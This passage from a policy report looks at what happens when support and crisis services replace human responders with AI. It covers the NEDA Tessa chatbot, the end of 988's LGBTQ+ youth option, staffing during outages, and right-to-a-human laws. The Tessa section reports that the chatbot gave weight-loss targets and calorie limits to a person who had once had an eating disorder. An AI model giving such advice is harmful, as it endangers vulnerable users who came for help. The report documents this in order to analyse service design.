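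In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that let the chatbot generate new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the organisation about it. In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa for help and received weight-loss targets and a daily calorie limit. NEDA took the chatbot down on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots.

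By the date NEDA had planned to replace its helpline with a chatbot, the helpline had closed and the chatbot was offline. It still offered a screening questionnaire and a map of treatment providers, and it told people in crisis to contact 988. It did not bring back the helpline staff. Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to people who would have used the helpline.

NEDA's chief executive later said that the helpline closure and the chatbot were separate decisions that people had conflated. That is hard to reconcile with the March 31 email to volunteers, which announced a move to "a moderated, fully automated resource, Tessa". But even if the decisions were separate, the organisation had no plan for what to do if Tessa failed.

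A volunteer, Faith Fischetti, asked at the time why NEDA couldn't have a chatbot to screen people and a human helpline behind it. Based on queueing formulas, this would probably have needed only a few responders on duty at a time. Seventy thousand contacts a year is 8 an hour if they arrive evenly around the clock. At 20 minutes each, five responders on duty would give a mean wait of about a minute and a half. If the chatbot had resolved half of the contacts, three responders would have kept the wait to just over two minutes. Conversations with distressed people probably take longer, and evenings would be busier, so NEDA would have needed more responders to keep waits this short. But it had a roster of at least 90 volunteers, and the harder problem was probably training and supervising them for crisis conversations.

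### 988's service for LGBTQ+ young people

The fourth case involved no AI. From September 2022, people under 25 who contacted the US 988 lifeline could choose a counsellor trained to support LGBTQ+ young people. They could press 3 on a call, text PRIDE or use the online chat, as The Trevor Project's *Closed* (2025) describes. SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees 988, ended the option on July 17, 2025.

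According to GAO, monthly contacts with the service rose from 1,752 in the first month to 69,571 in June 2025, the last full month. Of these, 42,977 were calls, 13,167 were texts and 13,427 were chats. The June total works out to about 97 contacts an hour, more than the whole team in the running example could answer. Monthly answer rates had been as low as 62% for calls, 47% for texts and 33% for chats.

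SAMHSA said the service had used up its money. Federal funding rose 11%, from $29.7 million in the 2023 fiscal year to $33 million in 2024, while demand grew many times faster. Congress later restored the funding for specialised services, but in March 2026 officials told GAO they were still working through the requirements.

People could still contact the general lifeline, where other counsellors had to answer them. The specialist centres had answered about 8% of all 988 contacts, so the rest of the network would have had about 9% more to answer if everyone had kept contacting 988. Nobody has published how many did. GAO reviewed monthly totals, which can't show whether people who once pressed 3 now use the general line or have stopped calling.

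The answer rates don't settle the question either, because the 2025 decline for texts and chats started before the closure. Officials blamed that decline on demand and longer conversations. The figures can show only that closing a service leaves tens of thousands of contacts a month that must go elsewhere or go unanswered.

### The AI and the queue can fail at the same time

A service can survive an AI fault if humans can cover for it, or a crowded human queue if the AI can take more of the work. But the two problems tend to happen together, and then the service is in trouble.

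Suppose the AI is faulty in 1% of hours and the human queue is overloaded in 5%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide for about 4 hours a year. But an AI fault sends more people to the queue, as in the earlier example of a benefits office whose AI kept explaining an old rule. If faults overloaded the queue half the time, the two would coincide for about 44 hours a year, ten times what a planner would estimate by multiplying the percentages.

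Unusual demand can also cause the AI fault. A storm, a new benefit rule or a bank failure brings questions the AI has never handled, just when the most people are asking them. NEDA's case shows a third link, the supplier. One company ran Tessa, changed it, and could take it offline, so every user lost it at once.

A second AI from another supplier reduces the risk from software faults. It helps less with new situations, such as a rule that changed yesterday. Models trained on similar text will probably make similar mistakes about the rule, while a human can read it and phone a colleague.

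### What an outage does to a small team

The better the AI, the smaller the team that has to cope if it goes offline. Suppose a better AI resolved all but 2 of the 42 routine cases an hour in the running example. The remaining 20 cases, nearly all urgent or serious, would bring about 10 hours of work each hour, and 13 responders could answer them about as promptly as 24 do now. If the AI then failed, 1,000 people an hour would reach those 13 responders.

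The outage also disables the detector, so responders can't tell who is in danger. In the table, we assume they spend five minutes on each person and, in the third column, answer in order of arrival. The last column adds a plain word list that runs on separate software and moves anyone who uses a listed phrase to the front of the queue. We gave the list the error rates of the 2022 telehealth word filter and allowed 32 minutes for each person truly in danger.

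| Responders left | People answered per hour | People in danger answered, out of 3, in order of arrival | The same, with a word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 288 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 13 | 156 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The word list is too crude for everyday use, but in an outage it would matter more than 11 extra responders. The roughly 93 people it flags each hour create about 9 hours of work, so a team needs at least 10 people to keep up. A service that wants to protect people in danger during an outage should keep at least that many responders, however good the AI becomes. Without the AI, the service could also ask each person whether they are in danger now, as Quebec's suicide prevention platform does.

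### How long it takes to rebuild

A service can lose its human backstop through attrition, without deciding to remove it. If the service in the running example replaced nobody and lost 20% of its staff a year, as Klarna does, its 24 responders would fall to 19 after one year. They could answer 57 people an hour, fewer than the 60 who arrive at normal demand. Cutting staff this way is safe only if the AI reduces the human workload at least as fast as people leave.

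Suppose the service noticed at that point and started hiring. Recruiting and training take two or three months, and until the recruits arrived, the team would leave 3 people an hour without help. Over ten weeks, in a service that runs day and night, that is about 5,000 people.

Crisis lines would probably take longer to restaff. State officials told GAO that the stress of the work, the pay and the round-the-clock hours made it hard to recruit and keep counsellors. One state described high turnover and a lengthy recruitment and training process. NEDA's volunteers would be even harder to replace, because their own recovery was part of what they offered, and once dispersed they would not easily regroup.

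The people who remain can also lose skills. New responders usually learn on easy cases, which an AI takes over first. Experienced staff who only approve the AI's drafts get less practice handling difficult conversations alone. There is little direct evidence of this in support services, but the remedy takes little time. If every responder handled one extra routine conversation from start to finish each shift, it would take 15 minutes of an eight-hour day, or about 3% of the team's time. The team could also use these conversations to compare human answers with the AI's.

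### What the service stops learning

Outsiders found Tessa's faults. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organisation, saw Tessa recommend "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. She sent screenshots to NEDA, which passed them on. Cass removed the text and said it had been part of the prewritten script, but the researchers denied writing it. Cass reported another incident early in 2023, this time with the generative feature. NEDA's chief executive said she didn't know which incident Cass meant. Tessa stayed online until Maxwell's screenshots caused a public controversy seven months after Ostroff's warning.

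A helpline worker who took over some of these conversations would probably have noticed sooner, since responders see what the AI said before the handoff. Without responders, a service relies on users to complain, and people who feel ashamed or unwell often don't.

Without responders, the service also can no longer check the AI by having them confirm urgent cases. It can count the cases the AI flags but can't tell how many were flagged correctly. Reviewers could still read a sample of conversations, but they would see only what people typed to the AI. A responder can ask a question and find out that someone who wrote about a late refund has no money left for food.

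Removing the human backstop improves the published measures, because a service with no human queue has no waiting time, abandonment or unanswered calls. NEDA's 46% figure and 11-day reply times disappeared when its helpline closed, but nobody had received an answer any faster.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require that customer service offer access to a human and that some chatbots have crisis protocols, but some situations fall under neither set of rules.

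California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must adopt and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must report the number of these referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

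New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires a protocol to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The chatbot must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law requires the operator to provide a human responder. The referral sends the person to a crisis line that somebody else pays for, so referrals add to demand on 988 without adding counsellors. California's annual counts should at least help crisis lines forecast that demand, though they can't use a yearly total to anticipate a sudden jump.

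Both laws also exempt chatbots that businesses use only for customer service. A shop's AI may well talk to customers in despair, but neither law requires the shop to have a plan for them. California's 15-minute rule for customer service gives customers a way to reach a human, but it treats suicidal customers the same as any others.

Spain has gone furthest in requiring human customer service. A law passed in December 2025 bars large companies and providers of basic services, such as electricity, water and telecommunications, from relying on automated answering alone. They must offer a person to customers who ask for one, and answer 95% of calls in under three minutes on average. Companies have until late December 2026 to comply.

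In the running example, 24 responders taking people in order of arrival answer 84% of them within three minutes at normal demand. Meeting the Spanish standard would take 27. If demand rose by 15%, those 27 would answer only 82% in time. Because the standard is an average, a company could probably fall below it throughout a short surge and still comply.

Decisions about benefits come under other rules. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. If a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person has a right to human intervention. If national law allows it, that law must include safeguards. These protections apply only to the decision, so they don't help someone who needs a person to explain a form. In the United States, the Missouri due process ruling applies to the state, not to companies.

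### A right to a human, without the humans

A legal right to talk to a person doesn't increase the number of people available to answer. Suppose a new law prompted 5% of the people in the running example to ask for a human immediately, up from 2%. Arrivals at the human queue would rise from 60 an hour to about 89, while the team could still answer only 72, so about 17 people an hour would go without help. If the service answered in order of arrival, some of them would be people in danger who lost their places to customers using the new right.

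Missouri's food benefit applicants had this problem with their interviews. California's exemption for emergencies and outages avoids a promise that can't be kept, but it suspends the right in many surges.

The objection is valid but incomplete, because people can use a legal right to challenge how a service is staffed. Missouri's applicants could go to court because the law entitled them to something, and their case made the office's abandonment figures public. In Australia, the union used a workplace tribunal to challenge a bank that wouldn't share its call volumes. In both cases, a legal claim forced an organisation to account for a staffing decision it had made in private. Without such a right, a service can remove all its responders, and outsiders have no legal grounds to ask what happened to the callers.

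The details of the right determine whether it changes staffing. A company can easily satisfy a duty to "offer" a human with a queue that nobody reaches the end of. Spain's version is stronger because it sets a time limit and the share of calls that must meet it, so a regulator can estimate how many staff a company needs. But a service can meet one overall target while failing its most urgent callers. In the running example, urgent callers make up a tenth of those who reach the queue, so a service could leave half of the urgent callers waiting for longer than three minutes and still answer 95% of all callers in time. A legal standard for health and crisis services would need a separate limit for urgent cases and a count of everyone who asked for a human and never reached one.
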